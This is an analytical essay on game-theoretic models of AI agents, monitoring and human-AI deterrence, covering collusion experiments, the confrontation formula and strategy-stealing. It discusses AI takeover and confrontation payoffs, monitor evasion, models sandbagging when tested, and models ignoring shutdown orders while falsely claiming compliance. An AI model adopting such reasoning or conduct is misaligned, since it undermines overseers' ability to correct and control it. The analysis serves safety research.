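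Reputation systems have a harder time with an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to steal a large sum. Suppose clients trust a new agent with 100, but trust it with 10,000 once it has 50 good reviews. An agent working for a thief can do 50 honest jobs and then steal 10,000. Its reputation was accurate until the last job, and the system made the theft more profitable by rewarding good conduct with greater trust. Ren and colleagues' self-interested agents weren't working for a thief, so their results can't show how often this would happen. A bond that grows with the size of the job would help, since the thief would have more to lose.

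### Public rules and automatic fines

Rules with automatic penalties don't depend on the agents' opinions of each other. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues used them against collusion between two firms run by language models (*Institutional AI*, 2026). In each round, both firms chose how much of two goods to produce, and each good's price fell as its total supply rose (a Cournot market). The firms could not talk to each other, but they could see past prices and quantities, and they could collude by each leaving one of the goods to the other.

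An earlier study, which this one replicates, shows why collusion is tempting. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity of that good. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If both compete, the equilibrium price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good and limits output to 60 units, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Collusion therefore earns each firm about 356 more a round, and buyers pay higher prices.

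Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared an unregulated market with two kinds of regulation. The first only added a ban on collusion to the firms' prompts. In the second, a program checked public data every round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits to reduce their fines.

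Their condition for deterrence is *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the probability of a penalty, *S* is its size and Δ*π* is the profit from collusion. It differs slightly from the formula above because the cheat keeps its gain even when penalized. With the earlier study's numbers, a 35% fine costs a colluding firm 630 and would deter collusion if imposed at least 56% of the time. A 75% fine costs 1,350 and would need to be imposed only 26% of the time.

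Each column of the next table summarises 90 runs. The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4 and measures how far the firms divided the market, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | Unregulated | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference on average, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

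Threats alone were seldom enough. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It was constantly correcting the market, and it's unclear whether the firms would have kept competing if the fines had stopped.

Penalties can produce compliance that is only apparent, and this experiment doesn't rule that out. The program looked for much the same patterns as the collusion score measures, so firms could have lowered the score by learning to avoid the program's triggers. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests that the change was partly real, but the fines themselves may account for some of the drop.

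Still, the experiment supports monitoring conduct instead of loyalty. The program didn't need information about whom a firm's agent served or what it intended, because a divided market shows up in public data. Many other harms don't. For example, an assistant that leaks its user's maximum price in a private negotiation doesn't change any number that an outside monitor can see.

### Why people may stop checking

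Users are often the only ones who see what their agent does, so much of the monitoring falls to them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that many will gradually stop monitoring. In his model, a user's habits respond to how competent the AI seems, how visible its errors are, and how much effort checking takes.

Little checking and an AI's apparent competence can reinforce each other. A user who mainly wants to get a lot done begins by accepting fluent answers with little checking. Few errors come to light, so the AI seems more competent and further checking seems unnecessary. Hila calls the result "throughput lock-in". He expects users who care more about accuracy to follow other paths, such as checking only when the stakes are high. These paths are plausible sketches, and he doesn't measure how many people follow each one.

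A choice that is sensible for each user can be bad for everyone, and Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose checking a report takes ten minutes. One report in 50 contains a serious error, and when it does, the user loses three hours and other people who rely on the report lose another ten. Per report, the average loss is 3.6 minutes for the user and 12 minutes for the others. The user saves time by not checking, but the group loses 15.6 minutes to save ten. When everyone both writes and relies on reports, everyone would do better if all checked.

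Hila proposes that institutions and shared standards commit people to checking. For example, a company could require a named employee to approve each report. But an employee who approves hundreds of reports a day faces the same temptation to skim. A malicious agent can also exploit this habit by behaving well until its user stops checking.

### Can oversight keep pace?

AI systems can do some of the checking, but the quality of the checks then depends on their loyalty. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a mathematical model of this problem for AI systems that help build new AI. In the model, cooperative work helps produce systems that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative work produces systems that resist oversight and pass that tendency on.

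At the start of the model, 5% of the work is uncooperative. Audits observe about half of this, and developers have fixed a little over half of the kinds of misbehaviour they know about, so fixes stop about 28% of uncooperative work. About 6% of cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work, and some of it goes into evading the monitors.

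With these central estimates, the uncooperative share in the model rises and settles at about 25%. At that point, 75 of every 100 units of work are cooperative and accidentally produce about 4.7 units of uncooperative work. The other 25 reproduce themselves, bringing the uncooperative total to 29.7. Better evasion has by then reduced the share that fixes can stop from 28% to about 19%, which leaves 24 uncooperative units. Stopping uncooperative work also destroys some output, so total work falls to 96 units and the uncooperative share stays at 25%.

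EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high-risk. Roughly tripling the monitoring effort would keep the share below that threshold, as would fixing known problems about six times faster. But faster fixing alone can't get it much below 8%, because developers can fix only problems that somebody has observed.

Monitoring also doesn't help if no one acts on what it finds. OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the June alert that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, and more sensitive monitoring would not have changed that decision.

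The level of misbehaviour that audits find can give some warning of a bad outcome, but it can never show that the outcome will be good. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different assumptions, and 35% of the runs ended well. Among runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today by the time AI did as much of the work as people, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the rest. Yet for every good run, there was a bad run in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's level indefinitely.

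Repeating audits later with better tools can show how much current audits miss. EleutherAI found that newer versions of an audit tend to report more misbehaviour in the same old models, as the model predicts. It recommends that developers keep old models, and records of the work those models did, for later audits. These would come too late to stop a particular traitor, but they would give a better estimate of how many traitors current tests miss.

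The 25% figure is a weak forecast because it assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. Several other inputs, including the advantage of evasion over monitoring, are little more than guesses. The model also assumes that monitors never flag cooperative work by mistake, so it can't show whether tripling the monitoring would be worthwhile. A more dependable lesson from the model is that fixing misbehaviour and observing it have to improve together.

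### Who watches the monitor?

Heavy monitoring concentrates power in whoever does it. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the authorities could revoke an agent's identity and freeze its deposit. If people come to work and trade mainly through agents, revoking a person's agent could shut them out of the economy. EleutherAI likewise warns that being able to halt AI development completely would require centralising a huge amount of power in the regulator.

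A monitor also has a principal, and its loyalty is as hard to verify as any other agent's. A government could use a register of agents to find those working for its critics, and a company that monitors a market could treat its own agents leniently. False alarms would make this abuse hard to detect, because a few deliberate false accusations won't stand out when 495 of 585 flagged agents are already innocent.

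Lighter penalties don't fully solve the problem, because they require more surveillance to keep cheating unprofitable. If the fine in the inspection game falls from 90 to 20, inspectors must catch 33% of cheats instead of 10%. If their test detects only half of the cheats they inspect, they must inspect two-thirds of all agents.

Openness offers some protection. In the collusion experiment, the enforcement program could impose only the penalties listed in its published rules, and it recorded every action in a permanent log. It refused 244 requests to suspend a firm because the conditions for suspension hadn't been met. Tomašev and colleagues prefer to hide the details of monitoring systems from the agents, so that agents can't game them. An agent that knows the thresholds can cheat right up to them, but if they're secret, the monitor can punish whomever it likes. A reasonable compromise is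 to publish the rules, the penalties and the overall inspection rate, and keep secret only who will be inspected next. Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught, so publishing the inspection rate need not weaken it.

Dividing the monitoring among several monitors can limit abuse even further, and may also improve accuracy. Suppose three monitors each use the test from the earlier example, and an agent is penalized only if at least two flag it. Together they would catch about 97 of the 100 malicious agents and wrongly penalize about 72 honest ones, compared with 495 for a single monitor. No monitor could get an agent penalized or cleared on its own. This would cost about three times as much, and it works only if the monitors answer to different principals and make independent mistakes. Monitors built on the same model might all miss the same malicious agents.

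## Can deterrence keep the peace between people and AI agents?

Deterrence keeps the peace when each side expects to lose more than it gains by attacking. Fines can deter small offences, but only if the authority that collects them survives the offence. If AI agents seized power from people, or people shut down every agent, nobody would be left to impose a penalty. Peace then depends on what each side would lose by ending the relationship, and on how quickly the balance of power is changing.

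### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. The AIs have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason about what humans will do, and are strong enough that neither side is certain to win a fight. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. Human attacks include shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely.

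| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking earns 2,000 more if the other side is peaceful and 1,000 more if it isn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful.

The type of game depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If a lone attacker received 2,900 instead of 5,000, attacking a peaceful opponent would be worse than staying peaceful, and the game would be a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation. They use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

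They expect humans to attack because AI systems are legally property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the courts and police would support the company. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and to act against anyone who might help its owner. The company gets all the benefits of shutting the AI down, while all of society shares the risk of retaliation.

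Threatening such an AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down and has nothing more to lose.

### Giving AIs something to lose

One possible solution is to give AIs a legal right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs with this right earn 1,500 by obeying their human owners, compared with 1,000 from a war. Humans earn 3,500 by exploiting obedient AIs, compared with 3,000 for leaving them alone. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour, so there is peace, though on poor terms for the AIs.

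This peace is fragile. If a lone attacker earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. The AIs would need more than 1,000 of that to obey, and the humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them, so no division could satisfy both. These rights also take as much from humans as they give to AIs, so AIs would have good reason to expect humans to repeal them.

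Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war would never have to face a court. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, which both sides would lose by going to war.

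In the model, each side earns 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking a peaceful opponent. The peace depends on neither side knowing when the trading will end. If they knew, both would have a reason to attack in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on. Cooperation can break down the same way in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

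Both sides also have to be extremely patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later payoffs for less, and say that adding it would generally just require more trades. But if a payoff one round from now is worth *δ* times as much as the same payoff today, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. Even a one-in-1,667 chance per round that trade will end for some other reason would make attacking as attractive as trading. Larger trades would require less patience. If each one earned 30, *δ* would need to exceed only 0.994.

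Even when each side gains more from peace than from attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein note. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth *V* in total to each side, and that the other side will either attack immediately or never. Trading is the better choice if the chance that the other side is peaceful exceeds 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). If *V* is 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure of the other. If *V* is 10,000, 17% is enough. Trade therefore makes peace safe only if it is worth much more than conquest. Salib and Goldstein think that the law could also help by giving both sides a shared reason to expect peace.

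Human history offers some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the wider evidence is mixed. In one review they cite, studies that linked trade with peace outnumbered those that found the opposite by about two to one.

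Humans must also have something to sell. An AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them if its own time is more valuable elsewhere. For example, it might pay a technician $300 to repair a server if doing the job itself would use computing time worth $500. This works as long as the AI is short of computer chips, which people don't need to survive. If it is short of energy, people are competing with it for the resource it values most. Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let humans starve.

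Property gives an agent something to lose only if the agent is acting for itself. If it secretly works for a criminal group, the group may not care whether the agent loses its savings, and any money the agent earns could help pay for the group's next attack. To deter agents like this, penalties have to reach whoever they work for.

### When confrontation pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI gains by seizing control. The AI earns 1 in each step that it keeps running. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability *p* at each step. If it confronts them, it pays a one-time cost *C*, and after that nobody can ever shut it down. The discount factor *γ* measures how much it values the future. Its net gain from confrontation is

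*Δ* = *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C* − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

The first term is the value to the agent of running forever after the takeover, starting from the next step. The last term is the value of cooperating and running until humans shut it down. The table shows how high the cost can be before confrontation is no better for the agent than cooperation.

| How much the AI values the future (*γ*) | Shutdown risk per step (*p*) | Confrontation pays if it costs less than |
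|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | Never pays |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Never pays |

Saklakov concludes that peace can be an equilibrium if *Δ* is negative, but not if it is zero or positive. If humans trust an AI that gains by fighting, it will fight. Humans who understand this will shut it down first, and an AI that expects to be shut down has no reason to cooperate.

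The argument has a gap because, in its formula, humans might shut the AI down at any step, even if they have chosen to trust it. If trusting it meant never shutting it down, *p* would be zero and *Δ* would be −1 − *C*, which is always negative, so peace would be an equilibrium for every AI in the model. The result therefore shows what happens when humans can't credibly promise to leave a cooperative AI running. That is probably realistic, since companies routinely retire old models.

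The formula also shows how the threat of shutdown can backfire. An AI that faces the same risk of shutdown however it behaves gains nothing by behaving well. If humans shut down only AIs that broke the rules, a cooperative AI would be at risk mainly from false alarms, which add to *p*.

Making a takeover harder is another way to deter it. Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, but it might instead succeed with probability *s* and otherwise end in shutdown. If *γ* is 0.99, *p* is 1% and *C* is 1, confrontation is worthwhile for the AI only if 99*s* − 1 exceeds 50.25, which requires a success rate above about 52%. Security that held the success rate to 40% would deter this AI without a threat of punishment.

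An AI that cares enough about people never gains by confronting them, because it counts harm to them as a large loss. But people may still shut it down if they can't tell that it is aligned. Saklakov points out that checking whether *Δ* is negative may be computationally infeasible for a complex system.

### Why rational opponents fight

War wastes resources that the two sides could have divided. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states nevertheless fight. Suppose humans and AIs are competing for something worth 1. War would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side, and humans would win with probability 0.7. On average, war would leave humans with 0.6 and AIs with 0.2, so both sides would prefer any peaceful split that gives humans between 0.6 and 0.8.

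Fearon argues that they might miss such a deal mainly because they have private information or cannot make binding promises. Private information can lead to war in the same way that it can keep a tenant and a landlord from agreeing on a rent.

Suppose humans think they are equally likely to face a weak AI, which would win a war 20% of the time, or a strong one, which would win 60% of the time. If everything at stake is worth 1, war is worth 0.1 to the weak AI and 0.5 to the strong one. Humans can guarantee peace by offering 0.5, which leaves them 0.5. If they offer just over 0.1, the weak AI accepts and they keep almost 0.9, but the strong AI fights and they end up with 0.3. The low offer gives humans about 0.6 on average, which is more than 0.5, so they make it despite the 50% chance of war. The strong AI can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same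 announcement to get a better offer.

For this reason, Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs. Testing an AI's abilities could help, but models have recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, according to research cited in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026). An AI has a reason to exaggerate its strength if it wants a better deal, or to hide it if it fears an early shutdown.

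### When AI power grows fast

Even with perfect information, the two sides may fight if one of them is rapidly becoming stronger. Suppose there are two periods, each worth 1. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on. If humans fight today, they win with probability 0.7, so war today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to them.

If people wait, the best they can hope for is to get everything today and then make a deal tomorrow. The AIs will accept that deal only if it gives them at least as much as a war tomorrow would.

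| | Humans' chance of winning falls to 10% | Humans' chance of winning falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Value to AIs of war tomorrow | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Most that humans can get tomorrow | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Most that humans can get from peace in total | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Value to humans of war today | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Outcome | Humans attack | A deal is possible |

If humans expect their chance of winning tomorrow to fall below 20%, they attack today, even though war leaves both sides worse off than a deal they could both keep.

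When the chance falls to 10%, for example, war today is worth only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AIs. To prevent it, they would promise humans 0.4 tomorrow, which would leave the AIs 0.6 and give humans 1.4 in total. But tomorrow the AIs could get 0.8 by fighting, so they would have no reason to keep the promise, and because humans know this, they attack today.

The danger therefore depends less on how strong AIs eventually become than on how far the balance of power shifts before the two sides can bargain again, so slower growth in AI power would help. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right for AIs to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in power would make human promises harder to believe. Making a later war more damaging to the AIs would also help. In the 10% case, raising the damage to them from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase the most that humans can get from peace to 1.3, which equals what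 they would get from war.

Trade can have the same effect, since war would destroy its benefits. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights based on trade avoid the problem of a rising power, but this is true only if the trade is valuable enough. In the 10% case, humans would need to gain at least 0.1 from trade tomorrow.

Mossakowski and Grass propose reducing human control gradually as an AI matures, and negotiating with it instead of constraining it. They agree with the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig that trying to keep a highly capable AI under control could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Totschnig also argues that even a short period in which humans and AIs can each harm the other could push them into war. The example supports this warning but also shows a risk in gradually giving up control. Doing so makes humans weaker later, which gives them more reason to attack now, unless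 they are already confident about what the AI wants.

Humans may also fail to act together. A company that earns money from an AI might keep it running even when humanity as a whole would be safer shutting it down. This makes humans less likely to attack preventively, but it also makes their threats less believable.

### Coalitions and an AI "Leviathan"

A real society has many people and agents, and they can join forces against an aggressor. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI that gains by seizing power could destabilise the whole system. He doesn't prove this, and such a coalition might prevent that.

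Suppose one agent has a strength of 3 and nine others have a strength of 1 each. The stronger side always wins and absorbs the loser's strength. The strongest agent can defeat any one of the others, but any four of them together can defeat it. If they wait while it defeats three of them, it will have a strength of 6, and the remaining six can only match it. If it then defeats a fourth, it will have a strength of 7 against their combined 5, and they can no longer stop it.

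The coalition must therefore act early, when most of its members aren't yet in danger. Those who fight suffer losses, so each member would rather leave the fighting to the others, as in the snowdrift game. One remedy is to refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't help, as norm enforcers do in Chassang's farming model.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, proposed a permanent coalition of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Cooperative AIs would jointly restrain any AI that turned against humans or the rest of the group. He calls it a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state powerful enough to keep the peace among its citizens.

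This fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. In the example above, an aggressor with a strength of 10 could defeat the other nine together. The coalition would therefore have to stop any agent, including its own members, from growing that strong.

The coalition could also turn against the people it protects. If its members share a lineage, they may all change sides together. In the attack on Hugging Face, most agents active on the shared message board joined the attackers instead of stopping them.

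Dai, Zhang and colleagues tested Hobbes's idea with language models in *Artificial Leviathan* (2024). A small group of agents, each given psychological drives, had to find enough food to survive in a simulated world. They could farm, trade or rob one another. At first they fought, but over time they submitted to one agent as an absolute ruler, and the society became largely peaceful.

This shows that language-model agents can produce a hierarchy that ends their fighting. It doesn't show that the ruler would protect people, since there were no people in the society. The models' training data probably included Hobbes and many accounts of his theory, so the agents may have been repeating a familiar story. The outcome, one agent with absolute power, is also what a coalition against aggressors is supposed to prevent.

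### Would AIs respect human property?

AIs might leave human property alone to protect their own. The blog RNWY summarises Guive Assadi's version of this argument. If a group of AIs seized everything humans own, each member would have to worry that the others might seize its property too. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might prefer to get a job, invest its wages and buy them, because a revolution is risky and needs partners it can't trust.

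Suppose ten AIs each own property worth 50 and could seize human property worth 100, splitting it equally. Each would gain 10. If breaking the norm against seizure creates a 30% chance that each AI will later lose its own 50, the average loss is 15, which is more than the gain. But if the human property is worth 400, each AI gains 40, which is more than the average loss. The fear of setting a precedent therefore protects people less as the value of what can be taken from them rises.

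It also assumes that AIs would see the seizure as a threat to themselves. They might instead adopt a rule that only humans can lose their property. People have often made such distinctions. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign creditors couldn't recover their loans from merchants it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The seizures damaged the wider economy, as Assadi's argument would predict, but the Inquisition continued them.

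Assadi's own example is the Bolsheviks' policy of War Communism, which collapsed because abolishing property made the economy so hard to coordinate. This too shows that expropriation can hurt the expropriator. But the Bolsheviks stayed in power and kept the largest industries, so the collapse did little to help the former owners.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points to another weakness in relying on AIs to restrain each other. Many AIs can disempower humans together even if none could do it alone, and they may not need an agreement to do so. If each AI takes a little more control because it expects the others to, humans can lose power without any AI planning a revolution. The fear of being next might even speed this up, since an AI that expects the norm to collapse has a reason to take its share early.

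### Do threats restrain language models?

The models above assume that AIs weigh costs and benefits rationally, but language models may respond to threats differently. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each AI could signal to its rival and then choose actions ranging from concessions to full nuclear war.

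Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made major concessions, even when it was losing badly. Conflicts also escalated faster when both sides had a reputation for carrying out their threats, although in deterrence theory such credibility usually encourages restraint.

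GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached. This fits the theory that a known last round weakens cooperation.

These simulations don't show that deterrence fails with AI in general. The models were playing national leaders in a fictional crisis, faced no real losses, and may have imitated the drama of the many nuclear war stories in their training data. As in the simulated towns, different prompts might produce very different results. The simulations also tested threats between AIs acting for rival states, not threats by humans against an AI's existence.

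There is a little evidence on that second kind of threat. Mossakowski and Grass cite experiments from 2025 in which language models ignored an instruction to shut down and falsely claimed to have obeyed it. Those experiments suggest that humans can't count on a shutdown order to work every time. They don't show whether the prospect of being shut down would make an AI behave better beforehand, which deterrence would require.

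## Is it enough that humans and loyal AI hold most of the resources?

Humans and loyal AIs could hold 99% of the world's resources and still lose control of the future. They would probably keep control if their AIs could do anything a hostile AI can do, and if nobody could gain by threatening to destroy things. But if a small faction can win by threats, or grows faster, the members of the majority have to act together to stop it.

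### Ninety-nine coalitions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that holding most of the resources can protect humans (*The strategy-stealing assumption*, 2019). Suppose unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human ones, controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. Suppose also that the humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and the same ability to gain influence. By symmetry, each of the 100 parties can expect to end up with 1% of the influence, so humans keep 99%.

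The argument that a majority of resources is enough relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the distant future, an equally large group of humans could gain about as much flexible influence by doing something equivalent. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that serves people would both buy land and build power stations, and would differ only in what they finally used them for.

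The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, in which players choose actions and divide a fixed total. A coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total. For a coalition of 99 players out of 100, *k* is 100, so the coalition can expect at least 99% of the total.

To prove this, Taylor divides the majority into *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the opposition. Every team chooses its actions by the same method as the opposition, but independently. The rules are the same for all *k* groups, so each has the same expected share, which is at most 1/*k*.

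The guarantee is weaker when the majority doesn't divide evenly into such teams. Suppose five players start with 1 each and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays 1, and the smaller group shares the money. Two allies choose different colours. If the other three all choose the same colour, they lose 3 in total. Their best reply is to split two and one, but they still lose 0.5 in total, which reduces their share of the money from 60% to 50%.

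In other games, a majority can get far more than its share. In one of Taylor's games, players pick a number, and only those who pick the most popular number share the prize. If there are 100 numbers and a majority secretly agrees on a random one, outsiders guess it only 1% of the time. But large groups are bad at keeping secrets, and Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The 99% guarantee avoids this problem because only members of the same small team need to share a secret.

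### The premise that matters most

Taylor's proof has three main premises: the total is fixed, so nobody can destroy part of it; the majority knows how the other side chooses its actions; and the game is symmetric, meaning that an action earns the same whoever takes it. Christiano adds that resources useful for one goal are useful for most others.

Symmetry is the most important premise, because it allows a human team to stand in for the AI, but it is also the hardest to believe. Taylor points out that in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation. A company that owns a port may do well to buy ships, but a company that owns a mine gains nothing by copying it. The majority would instead have to copy the other side's method of choosing a plan to suit its situation, and Taylor leaves open how to define such a method.

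Christiano treats the assumption as a good enough approximation to reason from, and lists eleven ways it could fail.

| What could go wrong | Example | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to align | The only powerful AIs anyone can build want paperclips | The most important failure |
| Values change over generations | Future people want a different world | Much less worrying than other changes in values |
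| Institutions follow their own ends | Society pursues whatever is easy to measure | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
| Human bodies are fragile | An AI threatens to release a plague | Storing people to revive later could work, but almost certainly won't be necessary |
| People can be manipulated | An attacker changes what an AI's principal wants | Avoiding it could mean giving up most human contact |
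| Some values spread more easily | A simple ideology beats a subtle one | More important than physical fragility |
| Bargaining rewards threats | 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half | Unsure, possibly serious |
| Some factions are reckless | A faction uses technology that could kill everyone | Probably minor |
| Simple goals are easier to combine | AIs agree on a joint goal while humans argue | Probably manageable |
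| Simulations matter | Much of humanity's influence runs through simulated worlds | Very uncertain, but no obvious threat to the argument |
| People want more than influence | Humans spend while the AI saves | A one-time loss that taxes might recover |

The first failure also makes it hard to see how humans would end up with 99% of the resources. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah writes that if people deploy AI without solving alignment, he expects unaligned AIs to get most of the resources. A 99% majority is more plausible if people mostly solve alignment but someone still builds an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice.

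The last failure can be large even if it happens only once. If the AI spends all of its 1% of resources on gaining influence and humans spend a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total spending on influence.

### Threats, bodies and defence

Lukas Finnveden points out in another comment that the premise of a fixed total fails if a faction is willing to destroy what it can't have. For example, a faction with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, it keeps 99%, or nothing if the faction carries out the threat. Giving in is therefore better if the chance that the faction carries out the threat is above 49.5%. The majority can't usefully make the same threat, because it has far more to lose.

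No payment would satisfy someone who wants extinction for its own sake. Wei Dai adds this case to Christiano's list and gives the example of people who want to end all suffering by ending all life. Christiano agrees that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

Human bodies create a similar imbalance, because a plague kills people but not computers. The imbalance could also favour humans, since AIs depend on power stations and chip factories that may be just as easy to attack. But an AI that serves a person has an extra weakness, because its enemies can also target that person, either by killing them or by changing what they want. People might accept living in a bunker to stay physically safe, but most would be less willing to stop talking to one another to avoid being manipulated.

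A small attacker's chances also depend on the balance between offence and defence. Suppose the majority has 99 units of strength and the attacker has 1. If the majority spreads its strength equally over 200 cities, each has about half a unit, so an attacker that only needs to match a city's defences can take any city it chooses. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, all 200 cities are safe. The majority could use its greater resources to retake a captured city, but not to undo a pandemic.

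### Does anyone have to copy anything?

One objection is that humans can't copy a strategy they can't see. Christiano replies that they don't need to copy it literally. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where you can sometimes prove that the second player has no winning strategy by showing that the first player could use any such strategy too, without watching the second play. Similarly, a loyal AI would look for good strategies by whatever procedure the unaligned AI used.

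Holding most of the resources is a good defense when the contest is over investment or technology. If a new kind of power station is profitable, a loyal AI of equal ability can discover it too. The defense is weaker against a surprise attack. A hidden AI might plan a single strike that disables human governments, whose locations it knows. The equivalent strategy for humans is to strike the AI first, but they can't do that if they don't know it exists.

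Wei Dai raises a different problem, which remains even when everything is visible. Suppose a person plays chess against a superhuman AI. The person can see that the opponent is gaining better positions, but can't keep up without handing every move to their own AI. An AI that acts only on plans its principal understands might lose in the same way. Christiano answers that a loyal AI could pursue resources useful for many goals and let people choose among the goals later. Its principal would then have to trust plans that nobody had fully checked, so an AI with a hidden loyalty could do more damage.

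### Values that win by expanding

Solving alignment would remove the most important item on Christiano's list, but good values might still lose, a concern Joe Carlsmith discusses in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He distinguishes the work from the values that direct it and the things those values protect. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' care for them directs it. Human values could likewise remain powerful even if AIs did nearly all the work.

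Carlsmith also distinguishes two kinds of harmful competition. In the first, such as an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement would benefit both. In the second, which is harder to resolve, one side wants what the competition produces. His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximiser would object to the waste, because it needs the material for paperclips. The locust-like agent has no reason to accept a treaty against burning galaxies, because it wants to burn them.

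A small advantage in speed could matter a great deal over such distances. If the slower side travels at 90% of the speed of light and the locust 1% faster, the locust reaches a galaxy a billion light-years away about 11 million years earlier, ignoring the expansion of space. If the first to arrive can hold the galaxy, the locust gets every distant galaxy unless the other side started much sooner.

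Other values have more ordinary disadvantages. An agent that refuses to lie or cause suffering has fewer strategies available than one without those limits. An agent that takes time to reflect may lose to one that acts at once, even if the hasty agent is making a mistake by its own standards.

Carlsmith concedes that his test is somewhat unfair, because he can choose a rival with the most dangerous of all possible values. No set of values could beat every imaginable competitor, and the worst competitors may never arise. But he also thinks there may be steady pressure towards valuing power for its own sake, so a society could drift towards such values even if no one designs an agent to have them.

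The danger depends partly on whether defenders have the advantage in space. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that they do, and estimates that leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's value by about 20% on average. Strong defences would protect both what humans already held and any galaxies that locusts reached first. The same commenter lists a race to launch probes as a separate danger.

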